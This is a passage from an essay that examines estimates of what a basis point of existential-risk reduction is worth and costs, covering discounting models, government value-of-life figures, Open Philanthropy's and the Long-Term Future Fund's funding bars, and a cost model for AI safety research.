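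A less visible problem with the formula is that Sempere's $5,000 for *X* matches Khorton's price for saving a whole life, but the formula applies it to every year of that life. If we instead use the charities' cost of about $100 per life-year, the first case falls from $70 billion to $1.4 billion. That is less than Khorton got by counting only people now alive, because the 5% discount makes the entire future worth only 20 years of life for the world's population. Alternatively, *X* could be what a year of life is worth to the person living it, but then the result would no longer be a comparison with charities.

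The same commenter objected mainly to the assumption of a constant population. Sempere replied that it gave a lower bound on the value of the future, presumably because humanity might grow. But Thorstad points out that demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline, perhaps permanently. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have 1.66 children on average and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. At $5,000 each, those people would add just $10 billion to $15 billion to the value of a basis point. Projections over many centuries are very uncertain, but the population could shrink, so assuming it stays constant doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

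### SoGive's range and the risk in later centuries

Ericson did not discount the future and took six estimates of how many beings extinction would destroy, from the eight billion people now alive to 5 × 10^55 beings across a very large region of space. Valuing each life at SoGive's standard of £5,000 produced the range of £4 billion to £2.5 × 10^55 per basis point. Ericson estimated all the money in the world at between £10^13 and £10^14.

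These are prices for a basis point of *cumulative* risk, which barely changes when a project makes only this century safer and later centuries remain dangerous. Ericson therefore tried to work out a separate price for a basis point of risk this century, assuming that risk stays constant unless people reduce it.

Ericson's smaller future lasts 800,000 years and contains 10^14 beings, so reducing cumulative risk by one basis point is worth £50 trillion. To achieve that reduction, humanity would have to cut its risk per century by 1,656 basis points. Ericson divided £50 trillion by 1,656 and got £30.19 billion per basis point of risk per century. The same method gave £1.5 × 10^52 for a future of 100 billion years and 5 × 10^55 beings.

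The division is a mistake because the cut of 1,656 bp has to hold in all 8,000 centuries, while the project Ericson wanted to price removes one basis point in one century. The 1,656 basis points also don't contribute equally. At a one-in-six risk per century, the chance of lasting 8,000 centuries is about one in 10^633, and halving the risk only improves it to about one in 10^302. More than half of the eventual one-in-10,000 chance comes from the last basis point. The method also assigns no value to surviving a few more centuries, which would be worth a great deal to the people living in them.

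*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) gives a formula that avoids these problems. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting the value of this century and of each later one humanity might reach. A project that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* raises the chance of survival by *f*, so it is worth *f* × *v*/*r*.

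At a one-in-six risk, *v*/*r* is six centuries' worth of people. Ericson's smaller future has 12.5 billion people per century, or 75 billion over six centuries. A basis point protects 7.5 million of them, which at £5,000 each are worth £37.5 billion. This is close to Ericson's £30.19 billion only by luck, because dividing 8,000 centuries by 1,656 amounts to counting 4.8 centuries of people, which is near the correct six. Ericson's larger future has a billion centuries, so the same division counts about 600,000 of them. For that future, Thorstad's formula gives £1.5 × 10^47, which is 100,000 times less than Ericson's figure.

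Ericson also wondered whether a funder should accept a higher price because cutting risk by that much would be very hard, or a lower one because it might be impossible. Neither adjustment is justified, because difficulty affects the cost of a basis point but not its value.

Thorstad's formula implies that the riskier we think the coming centuries are, the less a basis point of risk reduction now is worth, because humanity is less likely to survive to enjoy the time it gains. A basis point is worth a hundred times as much if risk is 0.2% per century as it is if risk is 20%. People who think extinction is most likely therefore have a weaker case for paying a high price, unless they expect the risk to fall to a low level later.

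Many of them do think so, because they believe humanity is in a time of perils. Thorstad's model for this case gives prices if we assume 10 billion lives per century, $5,000 per life and a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $405 billion | $89 billion | $25 billion |
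| 0.1% | $4 trillion | $690 billion | $25 billion |
| 0.01% | $40 trillion | $6.7 trillion | $26 billion |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards, because humanity is so unlikely to survive that long. The very high prices depend on both a short period of danger and a very large fall in risk. Thorstad doubts this will happen. He finds the usual appeals to humanity's growing wisdom too vague to support a fall of that size. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000.

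Thorstad's critics rely on an argument he leaves aside, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that we don't need to be confident that risk will fall to almost nothing. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity gets that far after avoiding a given catastrophe, the value of avoiding the catastrophe falls by a factor of 100, which makes little difference when the future might hold 10^52 people.

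The arithmetic is sound, and it works in the table too. Someone who is 99% sure that a basis point is worth $25 billion, but gives a 1% chance to the $40 trillion case, should value it at about $425 billion on average. But about 94% of that comes from the case they think is almost certainly wrong. A tenfold change in a probability that nobody can estimate well would change the price nearly tenfold. One commenter replied that this version of the argument needs a technology powerful enough to remove every other risk, which many people, including funders, will find harder to believe than the original claim that the future is big. Another thought that the chance of a payoff usually shrinks as the promised payoff grows, and saw no reason to exempt astronomical ones. (All of these calculations also assume that the future would be good on the whole, which some people doubt.)

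The argument may well persuade someone who values future people as much as present people that reducing existential risk does more good than distributing malaria nets. It is much less useful for setting a price, because it doesn't limit how high the price can go. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that even 10^52 is far too low and that the expected number of future people may be infinite, in which case a basis point would be worth any sum.

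### What governments pay to save a life

Governments use much larger figures per life than $5,000. When American agencies assess a safety rule, they look at how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand for a small increase. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

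*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from this $10 million, which implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, and therefore $1,000 to avoid one basis point. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to $330 billion, about 80 times the $4 billion that Coefficient Giving reported having directed since 2014. The $330 billion excludes the value to people outside the United States and to future generations.

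Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that such sums aren't absurd. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their own economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. With GDP at around $85,000 per person, that is roughly $3,400 each for a risk of 30 bp, or $113 per basis point if the response had removed all of the risk. That is much less than $1,000 per person, but it still adds up to about $37 billion per basis point for the whole country. Jones doesn't think the 4% was necessarily the right amount.

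Jones also built a model of how much a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI. In the main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it, or 50 bp. Spending a full year's GDP would remove 25 bp. With no weight on future generations, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of them.

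At least in the version of March 2025, these shares are inconsistent with his own valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and removes 33 bp, which are worth $33,000 at $1,000 each. The model appears to count ten years of reduced consumption as one, which would understate the cost tenfold. At $1,000 per basis point, even the first dollar spent in the main case would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. This problem probably invalidates the recommended shares of GDP, but not the $1,000, which doesn't depend on the model.

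Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same kind of valuation to a list of policies. They propose that the United States develop protective equipment and vaccines, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, reduce nuclear dangers and fund AI safety research. They expect these policies to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 10 bp. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so the 10 bp is not a reduction in extinction risk alone.

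With a world population under nine billion, such an event would kill at least five Americans in nine. Reducing the risk by 10 basis points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the country pays everything up front and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that American agencies use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. That is about $65 billion per basis point, compared with a cost of at most $40 billion per basis point. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

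They chose these inputs to be cautious. With their best guess of 50 bp, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But if a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, their cautious case gives $412 billion in benefits, which barely covers the $400 billion cost.

The weakest input is the 10 bp risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claiming that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This may be a low bar, as they say, but the policies would have to remove about a twentieth of the total risk over the decade, which they put at about 1.85%, and they don't estimate how much each policy contributes. If the policies reduced risk by only 5 bp, the cautious case would fail.

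*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses their method with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants were much less worried than Ord. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Reducing that risk by a hundredth, or one basis point, is worth $27.5 billion to the United States at $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The superforecasters put the risk by 2050 at only 0.3%, but reducing it by a hundredth is worth more: $34.5 billion, or $115 billion per basis point. The 2050 value is higher because the calculation places all the deaths at the end of the period, and discounting to 2100 divides their value by about ten.

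| Calculation | Value of a life | Deaths and discounting | Value of one bp to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | $10 million | Everyone dies, no discounting | $330 billion |
| Tournament forecasts to 2050 | $7 million | Everyone dies, 3% a year | $115 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | $7 million | Five in nine die, 7% a year for ten years | $65 billion |
| Tournament forecasts to 2100 | $7 million | Everyone dies, 3% a year | $27.5 billion |

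The four estimates differ by a factor of 12, which is very little in this subject, and the table shows why. The forecasters thought extinction far less likely than Ord did, but that doesn't contribute to the difference, because cutting the risk by one basis point saves the same number of living people in expectation whether the total risk is 1% or one in six.

Applying the American value of a life to everyone in the world raises the 2100 figure to $722 billion. No government pays that much for foreign lives, although American climate policy has counted harm to foreigners. A donor who compares the risk with malaria nets would value a life at $5,000 instead of $7 million, as a reader of the post suggested, which reduces the figure to about $516 million. That is an eighth of the $4 billion break-even price, because discounting future deaths at 3% a year gives a death in 2100 much less weight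 than a child's death from malaria today.

### Why the value doesn't set the price for a limited budget

Suppose a fund has $10 billion and can buy 20 basis points at $100 million each, another ten at $300 million each, and any number after that at $800 million each. The first thirty cost $5 billion. The fund spends the other $5 billion at $800 million per basis point, which is its funding bar. It would buy the same things whether a basis point was worth $4 billion or $40 trillion, because a higher value multiplies the benefit of every purchase by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. One commenter on Zhang's question remarked that a funder would spend the same amount each year even if we added an entire galaxy to the value of the Earth.

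The value matters if it is lower than the bar. A donor who discounts deaths at 3% a year and values a basis point at $516 million should stop after the first thirty basis points and give the remaining $5 billion to malaria nets. So a donor can use the lives-based figures as ceilings, to decide when to leave existential risk for another cause, but not to choose between projects below the ceiling. Sempere came to see his own figures this way. He called them upper bounds that "don't bind", since cheaper reductions were probably available, and thought it was more useful to estimate what those reductions cost.

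A government can raise more money, and Shulman and Thornley recommend that it fund every project whose benefits to its citizens exceed the cost. They warn against counting the astronomical value of the far future among those benefits. A government that did so would have to cut pensions and medical care and hold back useful technologies for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. With values based on its own citizens' lives, the United States could reasonably pay $40 billion for a basis point. At that price, the $50 billion that Skade assumed the effective altruism movement had would buy 1.25 basis points.

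## Inferring a funder's bar from its grants and statements

Outsiders can also try to work out a funder's bar from how it spends its money. Economists call this revealed preference, because people's choices can show what they would pay even if they have never named a figure.

Suppose a funder ranks its options by cost per basis point and funds them in order until it has spent its budget. Its bar lies between the highest cost per basis point it accepts and the lowest it refuses. Say it makes four grants of $10 million each, which reduce risk at $20 million, $40 million, $90 million and $150 million per basis point, and turns down a project at $400 million. Its bar is then between $150 million and $400 million per basis point. The four grants together remove about 0.93 basis points for $40 million, an average of $43 million per basis point. Dividing the funder's spending by the risk it has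 removed therefore gives less than a third of its true bar.

### What outsiders can't see

Open Philanthropy publishes the grants it makes but not the requests it turns down. A grant shows that the bar was low enough to allow it, but without the refusals nobody can tell how much lower the bar was. Even a known refusal may only mean that the funder expected somebody else to pay.

Funders also turn down good projects because they lack the staff to assess them. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers tried not to assess large numbers of early-career applicants one by one. Each assessment could take a lot of work for a small grant, so they preferred investigations that might lead to larger grants and left the rest to organisations like EA Funds. If checking a $20,000 grant takes $20,000 of staff time, the project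 costs twice as much per basis point as the grant alone suggests. A funder that refuses it may still be willing to pay the same price per basis point for a larger project.

Some grants have little to do with the bar. When Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants in November 2022, it still honoured its existing commitments and paid to avoid harmful disruption to its grantees' core work. Some of that money may have gone to projects it would have refused as new applicants. Other grants may do much of their good by turning an acceptable future into an excellent one. Cotra expected a non-trivial share of Open Philanthropy's impact to come from such improvements, and said its grantmakers didn't finely separate them from reductions in existential risk. Such a grant would look expensive to anyone who counted only how much it reduced existential risk.

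The most serious difficulty is that funders seldom publish how much risk they expect a grant to remove. An observer has to estimate that number, as Zhang did for his one unnamed project, and the inferred bar depends heavily on the estimate. If a funder expects a $10 million grant to remove 0.01 bp, it is willing to pay $1 billion per basis point, but an observer who expects the same grant to remove 0.1 bp would infer $100 million.

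### The $200 trillion estimate

In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 interview, Cotra gave Open Philanthropy's own estimate that one use of its money would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Many people have since quoted this as Open Philanthropy's willingness to pay, although Cotra was only estimating the cost of that use.

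She was then a senior research analyst on what Open Philanthropy called the "last dollar" project. If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder gives away does less good than any other. Spending a dollar today leaves one dollar less for the end, so the real cost of a grant is whatever the last dollar would have bought. The funder should therefore pay for everything it finds that does more good per dollar than its last dollar, and keep the rest of its money. Its bar is then the cost per basis point of whatever the last dollar buys.

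For global health, Open Philanthropy already had a minimum value for its last dollar. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, could take all of Open Philanthropy's money and still find recipients who were about equally poor. These recipients were roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, so Cotra expected each dollar to do about 100 times as much good for them. Her team wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could absorb a great deal of money at a roughly constant cost per basis point.

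They looked for it in biosecurity because biotechnology is expensive and many scientists already worked on related problems. Open Philanthropy thought AI was probably the bigger risk, but so few people worked on it that nobody could be sure of finding enough to fund. Open Philanthropy had also looked into climate change and judged it substantially less promising from a longtermist perspective.

Cotra's team chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. At the time, developing a vaccine or antiviral and starting to distribute it took several months to a year. They thought heavy spending on many fronts could cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money might pay to develop and stockpile vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses. It might also pay for tools to sequence a new virus on the spot and predict which molecules would bind to it, avoiding some of the trial and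 error in developing drugs.

Cotra assumed that humanity would develop these abilities eventually, and that the money would only bring them forward by several months or a year. The project therefore removes only part of the existential risk from pathogens, and only for those months. As an invented example, suppose pathogens pose an existential risk of 2 bp a year and a fast response would halve it. Having the technology in 2040 instead of 2041 would then remove 1 bp, so if the research cost $20 billion, the price would be $20 billion per basis point. Cotra didn't give her own inputs in the interview, beyond saying that the cost ran to billions of dollars for a small fraction of a world saved.

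She thought the result was quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of world output. But her team had meant the estimate to be conservative. Open Philanthropy would probably spread its longtermist money across several fields, and it believed work on AI risk was currently more cost-effective than the pathogen project.

The estimate was mainly meant to show whether longtermist giving could make use of all of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy had to decide how to divide its giving between longtermism and other worldviews. Cotra's team was confident that global health could use all the money and still do a lot of good, but was less sure about longtermism. There would have been little reason to give longtermists a second billion dollars if it would achieve nothing, but the pathogen project made that seem unlikely. The estimate didn't change how quickly Open Philanthropy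 expected to spend in the short term, because finding suitable grantees was still the bottleneck.

Zhang read the figure as a funding bar of $20 billion per basis point. This confused him because it was far from his own estimates of what marginal money could do and from what Open Philanthropy's grants seemed to imply. He believed projects just short of Open Philanthropy's standard would reduce risk for much less than $20 billion per basis point. One explanation he considered was that its grantmakers were about a hundred times less optimistic than he was about reducing risks other than AI.

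Another forum user replied that the $20 billion figure was a lower bound on how much good marginal money could do. A lower bound on cost-effectiveness is an upper bound on the bar when the bar is stated as a price per basis point. A funder that can always buy basis points at $20 billion each should never pay more than that elsewhere, but it may be able to spend all its money on cheaper ones and never need to fund the pathogen project.

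Zhang then asked why a funder would want this kind of bound. He thought an upper bound on the good done by the last dollar would be much more useful, because a funder could safely fund any project that beat it. A funder can use the pathogen estimate only to rule out projects that cost more than $20 billion per basis point. The other user suggested that the estimate was useful mainly for comparing longtermist projects with global health, and claimed that the pathogen project was far better than the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell.

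Zhang checked this by dividing $200 trillion by the eight billion people now alive, which gives $25,000 per person. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for about a fifth of that, so the pathogen project does worse if only present lives count. It does slightly better than GiveDirectly, which would need $34,000 to do as much good as saving a young child's life. That figure follows from GiveWell's estimate at the time that a charity eight times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly could do that much good with $4,250.

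Zhang would probably still have chosen the pathogen project over malaria nets, but his reason would be that he gives weight to the long-term future, and he described this as "a values claim, not an empirical one". The other user accepted the correction and narrowed the claim to say that people who already think the long-term future matters a great deal should believe that longtermist projects can absorb at least $10 billion very effectively. Sempere makes the same distinction in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, noting that the $200 trillion comes from trying to beat global development, and that a funder might accept it for that purpose and still expect to find much cheaper ways of reducing existential risk.

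Cotra's $20 billion is a maximum, so it belongs in the upper-bound column of SoGive's table, but Ericson put it in the "middling" column. Moving it lowers the middling median from $1 billion to $650 million and raises the upper-bound median from $5.17 billion to $10 billion.

Cotra's other remarks that winter suggest that the real bar was well below $20 billion per basis point. When someone in the question session asked what she would do with $10 billion that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to do soon, she replied that there weren't $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to support at the time. She expected more and better ones in the medium term and would save the marginal dollar for them. If she had thought $20 billion was a reasonable price for a basis point, she could have started funding pathogen research. By preferring to wait, she implied that she expected to pay less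 than that, though not how much less.

She was already working on a second estimate, on AI. She imagined ten projects that could each take a tenth of the money, instead of looking for one that could take all of it, and tried to make a best guess about where most of the spending would really go. This would have been much closer to a funding bar, but she gave no result in the interview.

### Ranking grants without pricing them

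After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it would have to "raise" its bar, which in the terms used here means tightening it. The FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of longtermist organisations, and many of them now needed other funding. Open Philanthropy had more applicants and less capital than a year before, the latter partly because Meta's share price had fallen. The longtermist community was also growing, and Open Philanthropy had been spending faster. It paused most new grants for AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism while it worked out the new bar.

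According to the same announcement, the old bar had no "crisp formalization". Grantmakers had general guidance on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on a new bar, described that work two months later in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. He and his colleagues ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by funders associated with FTX. They aimed to rank the grants so that, if they could make only one of any two, they would choose the higher-ranked one. They used both rough estimates and grantmakers' intuitions, and sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since an organisation's first million dollars might do much more good than its second.

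They then divided the list into tiers and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. To decide how much they could afford, they worked out what level of spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. They agreed, with "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in the top four tiers and some projects in the fifth, for instance if assessing them didn't take too much time.

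About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have met the standard for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new bar. He added that this didn't make the other 45% bad grants.

This closely resembles the ranked list in the simple theory of a funder's bar, but it has no prices. A grantmaker judges whether a project clears the bar by comparing it with a familiar grant near the bottom of the fourth tier. We can't tell how much less Open Philanthropy was now willing to pay just from the fact that 45% of past spending would fail, because that depends on how much the costs of its grants varied.

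Suppose the funder's old bar was $1 billion per basis point, its cheapest grants cost $10 million per basis point, and its spending was spread evenly across each doubling of price between them. Cutting the most expensive 45% of spending would tighten the bar to about $126 million. If the cheapest grants instead cost $100 million per basis point, the same cut would tighten it to about $355 million. The published percentages fit both cases equally well, and would still fit if all the prices were ten times higher or lower.

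Karnofsky agreed that a bar based on value would be better in theory. Open Philanthropy would estimate how much good each grant did per dollar, perhaps using the reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe as a rough proxy. It would then fund anything better than the worst grant it ever expected to make, which is Cotra's last-dollar rule. But he had tried this and seen others try, and the results had never persuaded him to change what he would have recommended using more informal methods. He didn't think the approach was hopeless, but he thought doing it well enough to affect decisions would take much more time, which his staff could better spend on finding and assessing grants.

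So two years after Cotra's interview, the largest funder in the field had no price per basis point that it trusted enough to act on. People who infer its bar to the nearest hundred million dollars are claiming more precision than its own grantmakers had.

One reader asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list of tiers, noting that it was far more open about its bar in global health. With the list, other people could have applied their own estimates of risk to the grants on either side of the bar. Several grantees said they would be happy for others to see their tiers. Another reader argued that people would treat a tier as a verdict on an organisation rather than on a single grant, and would not know most of the information behind it. Someone else thought that such a quick exercise could easily have put a grant one tier too high or too low. An error of that size would matter a great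 deal because the bar was the line between the fourth and fifth tiers.

Open Philanthropy had also adjusted its bar for global health in 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* attributes the change to a stock market decline that reduced its available assets. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities but gave $350 million. It can state this bar as a price per year of healthy life because researchers can count deaths and illnesses with and without a programme, which nobody can do for existential catastrophes.

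Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay level or rise even with a tighter bar, because there were now many more good projects that nobody else was funding. Total spending would therefore have been a misleading guide to these changes. Across all its causes, Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $400 million in grants in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported that annual giving had since passed $750 million. An outsider might have taken this growth as a sign that the bar was getting looser.

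### The Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark

The Long-Term Future Fund looks like a more convenient source for a bar, since any donor could give to it. William Kiely used it to answer Zhang's question in 2021. He started with a remark by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who said he would give to this fund rather than EA Funds' global health fund and expected it to be "perhaps 10-100x more cost-effective".

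Kiely assumed that the global health fund did as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, which could do the equivalent of saving a child's life for $4,250. At that price, saving the 800,000 lives that a basis point represents would cost $3.4 billion. A fund 10 times as cost-effective must remove a basis point of risk for $340 million, and one 100 times as cost-effective must do so for $34 million. Kiely summarised the range as about $100 million.

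Kiely introduced this method as a wrong one because it starts from the conclusion. He took Todd's opinion of how good the fund was and calculated what a basis point would have to cost for that opinion to be correct. Anyone who wants to know whether the fund is 10 to 100 times as good as global health charities first needs to estimate how much risk its grants remove. Kiely's figure contains no information about that beyond whatever Todd had in mind when he made the remark.

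The calculation also assumes that Todd was thinking only of people whom the fund might save from extinction in the next hundred years. Kiely pointed out that the fund's grants might also save people from smaller disasters, and that preventing extinction makes future generations possible. If Todd included any of this in his 10 to 100, the fund removes less risk per dollar than Kiely calculated. Suppose nine-tenths of the good Todd had in mind went to future people. The range then becomes $340 million to $3.4 billion. Todd may well have counted them, since they are the main reason for having a longtermist fund, and someone who gives them much more weight than this would get a far higher price from the same remark. (Kiely also treated the average person's life as equal in value to a young child's. Correcting for the years they have left would lower the price, but only by a factor of about two.)

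Even with the right inputs, the method estimates the cost per basis point of donating to a small fund, which may be much lower than the most a large funder should pay. Open Philanthropy could not have put billions into the Long-Term Future Fund at anything close to that cost.

The Long-Term Future Fund later published the kind of information that revealed preference theory requires. Its August 2023 post, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, warned donors against assuming that their money would pay for a charity's average work, or even its best. The post described fictional grants that resembled real ones and showed which of them the fund's managers would fund at different levels of donations. In November 2023 the fund published fictional versions of the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money, each based on one to three real ones. A later post, *The Grant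 Decision Boundary*, listed projects that the fund had only just accepted or rejected.

These lists show projects on both sides of the bar, which Open Philanthropy's published grants do not. But they describe the bar only through examples, so a reader who wants a price must still guess how much risk each project would have removed. One borderline case was a six-month stipend for independent research on AI safety. If such a stipend costs $40,000, it meets a bar of $100 million per basis point only if it lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by at least one in 25 million. At $1 billion per basis point, one in 250 million is enough. Few people could say with any confidence whether a particular researcher's next six months would meet both thresholds, only the second, or neither.

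Sempere planned to use the Long-Term Future Fund as a reference point for SoGive but decided against it. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, he says that the fund's returns diminish quite steeply, so the benchmark would move whenever the fund's income changed. Its results also vary from year to year, as some of its bets succeed and others fail. For example, he supposes that the fund's value might be 0.1 in 2022 and 10 in 2024, in arbitrary units. A donor who used the fund as a threshold would then set a bar a hundred times lower in 2022 than in 2024.

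He also thought SoGive could choose better grants, because it could spend much longer on each one than the fund's managers did. This seems a good reason for SoGive not to copy the fund's decisions, though more time per grant doesn't guarantee better choices. He acknowledged that some of his other reasons were personal. He was more sceptical than the managers about technical AI safety research and more worried about dangers nobody has thought of yet. He also believed, based on unpublished research, that the fund didn't have a great track record.

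Sempere warns that other funders may have beliefs and constraints that a donor doesn't share. Two funders who watch each other may end up in a game of chicken, where each holds back in the hope that the other will pay. Their reasoning may also be circular if each sets its bar by the other's. He still accepts the basic argument for comparing projects with a fund, which is that a donor who can't do better than the fund should give to it. Donors will lose that option when the Long-Term Future Fund closes.

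A large share of the fund's money went to technical AI safety research, so Sempere thought it made more sense to estimate the effect of an extra dollar of that research directly than to add the step of modelling the fund.

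## Estimating what a basis point costs to buy

A funder's grants show at best what it was willing to pay. Finding out what the money bought requires estimating how much risk the projects removed. Ericson conceded in the post for SoGive that there is no clearly reliable way to do this for a single project, and warned that charities' estimates of their own effect are likely to be biased. The existing figures come from rough models, or occasionally from no model, and range from about $1 million to $20 billion per basis point.

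### Why nobody can run a trial

Researchers can measure the effect of malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not others, then comparing the number of deaths. A similar trial for existential risk would need about 46 million Earths in each group to distinguish a 3% chance of catastrophe from a 2.99% chance, at the error rates medical researchers usually accept. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* therefore lists randomised trials as impossible.

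Even a perfect trial would not settle how to share the credit. Suppose a donor, a researcher and a regulator together reduce risk by 3 bp, and none of it would have happened without all three. If a trial removed only the donor, the whole reduction would disappear, so the donor would get credit for all 3 bp. The same is true of the other two, so their credits would add up to 9 bp. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit so that the shares add up to the real total, which here means 1 bp each. The donor's cost per basis point is then three times what the trial would suggest. Calculating Shapley values would require even more copies of the world than a trial does, but as a crude substitute, Sempere suggests reducing a project's estimated effect in proportion to the number of people or steps it depends on.

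Researchers can sometimes use experiments to measure a project's intermediate results. A fellowship for new researchers could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected to see whether the first group later did better work. Sempere thinks most projects are unlikely to have such natural experiments because the samples are so small, although a fellowship could pool several years of applicants. The comparison would measure careers or papers, so somebody would still have to judge how much existential risk a good paper removes.

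Without a trial, one way to estimate a project's effect is to judge the probability of each step it depends on and multiply them. A hypothetical research project costs $500,000. It has a 10% chance of producing a technique that works, a 20% chance that nobody else would have found the technique in time, and a 25% chance that AI companies adopt it. If adoption would lower existential risk by 10 basis points, the project removes 0.05 basis points on average, which costs $10 million per basis point. If each of the three probabilities is twice as high as it should be, the true cost is $80 million per basis point. Sempere warns that people who push this kind of estimate far enough may stop trusting it themselves.

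The other replacement is to estimate what a whole field has achieved and divide by what it cost. Sempere prefers this for AI safety because the field's total effect is large enough to have intuitions about, while one researcher's effect is so small that it is hard to picture. Ericson similarly suggested applying a threshold to broad categories of projects, since estimates for individual projects would give false precision.

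### Sempere's model of AI safety research

Sempere built his model some years before he published it, and he cites a 2022 estimate of the field's size. He wanted a benchmark that could use a reasonable amount of money, and chose funding for talented PhD students to do technical AI safety research. His example was MATS, a programme that matches new researchers with mentors.

The calculation multiplies the number of people in the field by their annual cost and by the average number of years they have worked, then divides by the risk they have removed. For example, 1,000 people at $100,000 each per year for five years cost $500 million. If they have removed 20 basis points of risk, each basis point cost $25 million.

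Sempere gave a range for each input. SoGive added a note that doubted all four.

| Input | Sempere's range | SoGive's suspicion | Price per bp if SoGive is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk the field has removed | 0.01% to 2% | Could be higher | Lower |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 | Could be lower | Lower |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | Could be higher | Higher |
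| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years | Could be much lower | Lower |

Sempere estimates a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Combining the most favourable end of every input would give about $315,000, and combining the least favourable ends would give $10.5 billion. His range is narrower because he drew the inputs at random, at least thousands of times, and four independent inputs are rarely all at their extremes together.

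The amount of risk removed matters most, since its upper end is 200 times its lower end, and it is also the input with the least evidence. Sempere reasoned that the field's effect must exceed 0.01% because it was not completely insignificant, and that it was definitely below 5%. He settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit. People can count researchers and look up salaries, but they can't observe how much risk the field removed, so anyone who disagrees with Sempere about it will get a different price even if they measure the other inputs carefully.

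The model also gives an average cost for everything the field has done, but a donor needs to know what the next researcher would add. If the most promising people and ideas came first, the next researcher will achieve less than the average one. Sempere answers that MATS selects its participants carefully and so probably does at least as well as the average for the field. That is plausible for a programme of its present size, but would be harder to believe for one ten times larger.

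### Which average to use

The median of Sempere's simulated prices is $26.7 million per basis point, and more than 95% of the prices are probably below $1.3 billion. But the mean is about $94 billion, which would make AI safety research look hopelessly expensive to a donor who relied on it.

To see how this happens in a simpler case, imagine 100 equally likely scenarios. In 99 of them a basis point costs $25 million, and in the last the researchers achieve almost nothing, so a basis point costs $10 trillion. The mean price is about $100 billion. But a donor who spends $1 billion removes 40 basis points in each of the first 99 scenarios and almost none in the last. That is 39.6 basis points on average, so the donor pays about $25 million for each expected basis point. The bad scenario lowers the expected risk reduction by only 1%, but it accounts for nearly all of the mean price.

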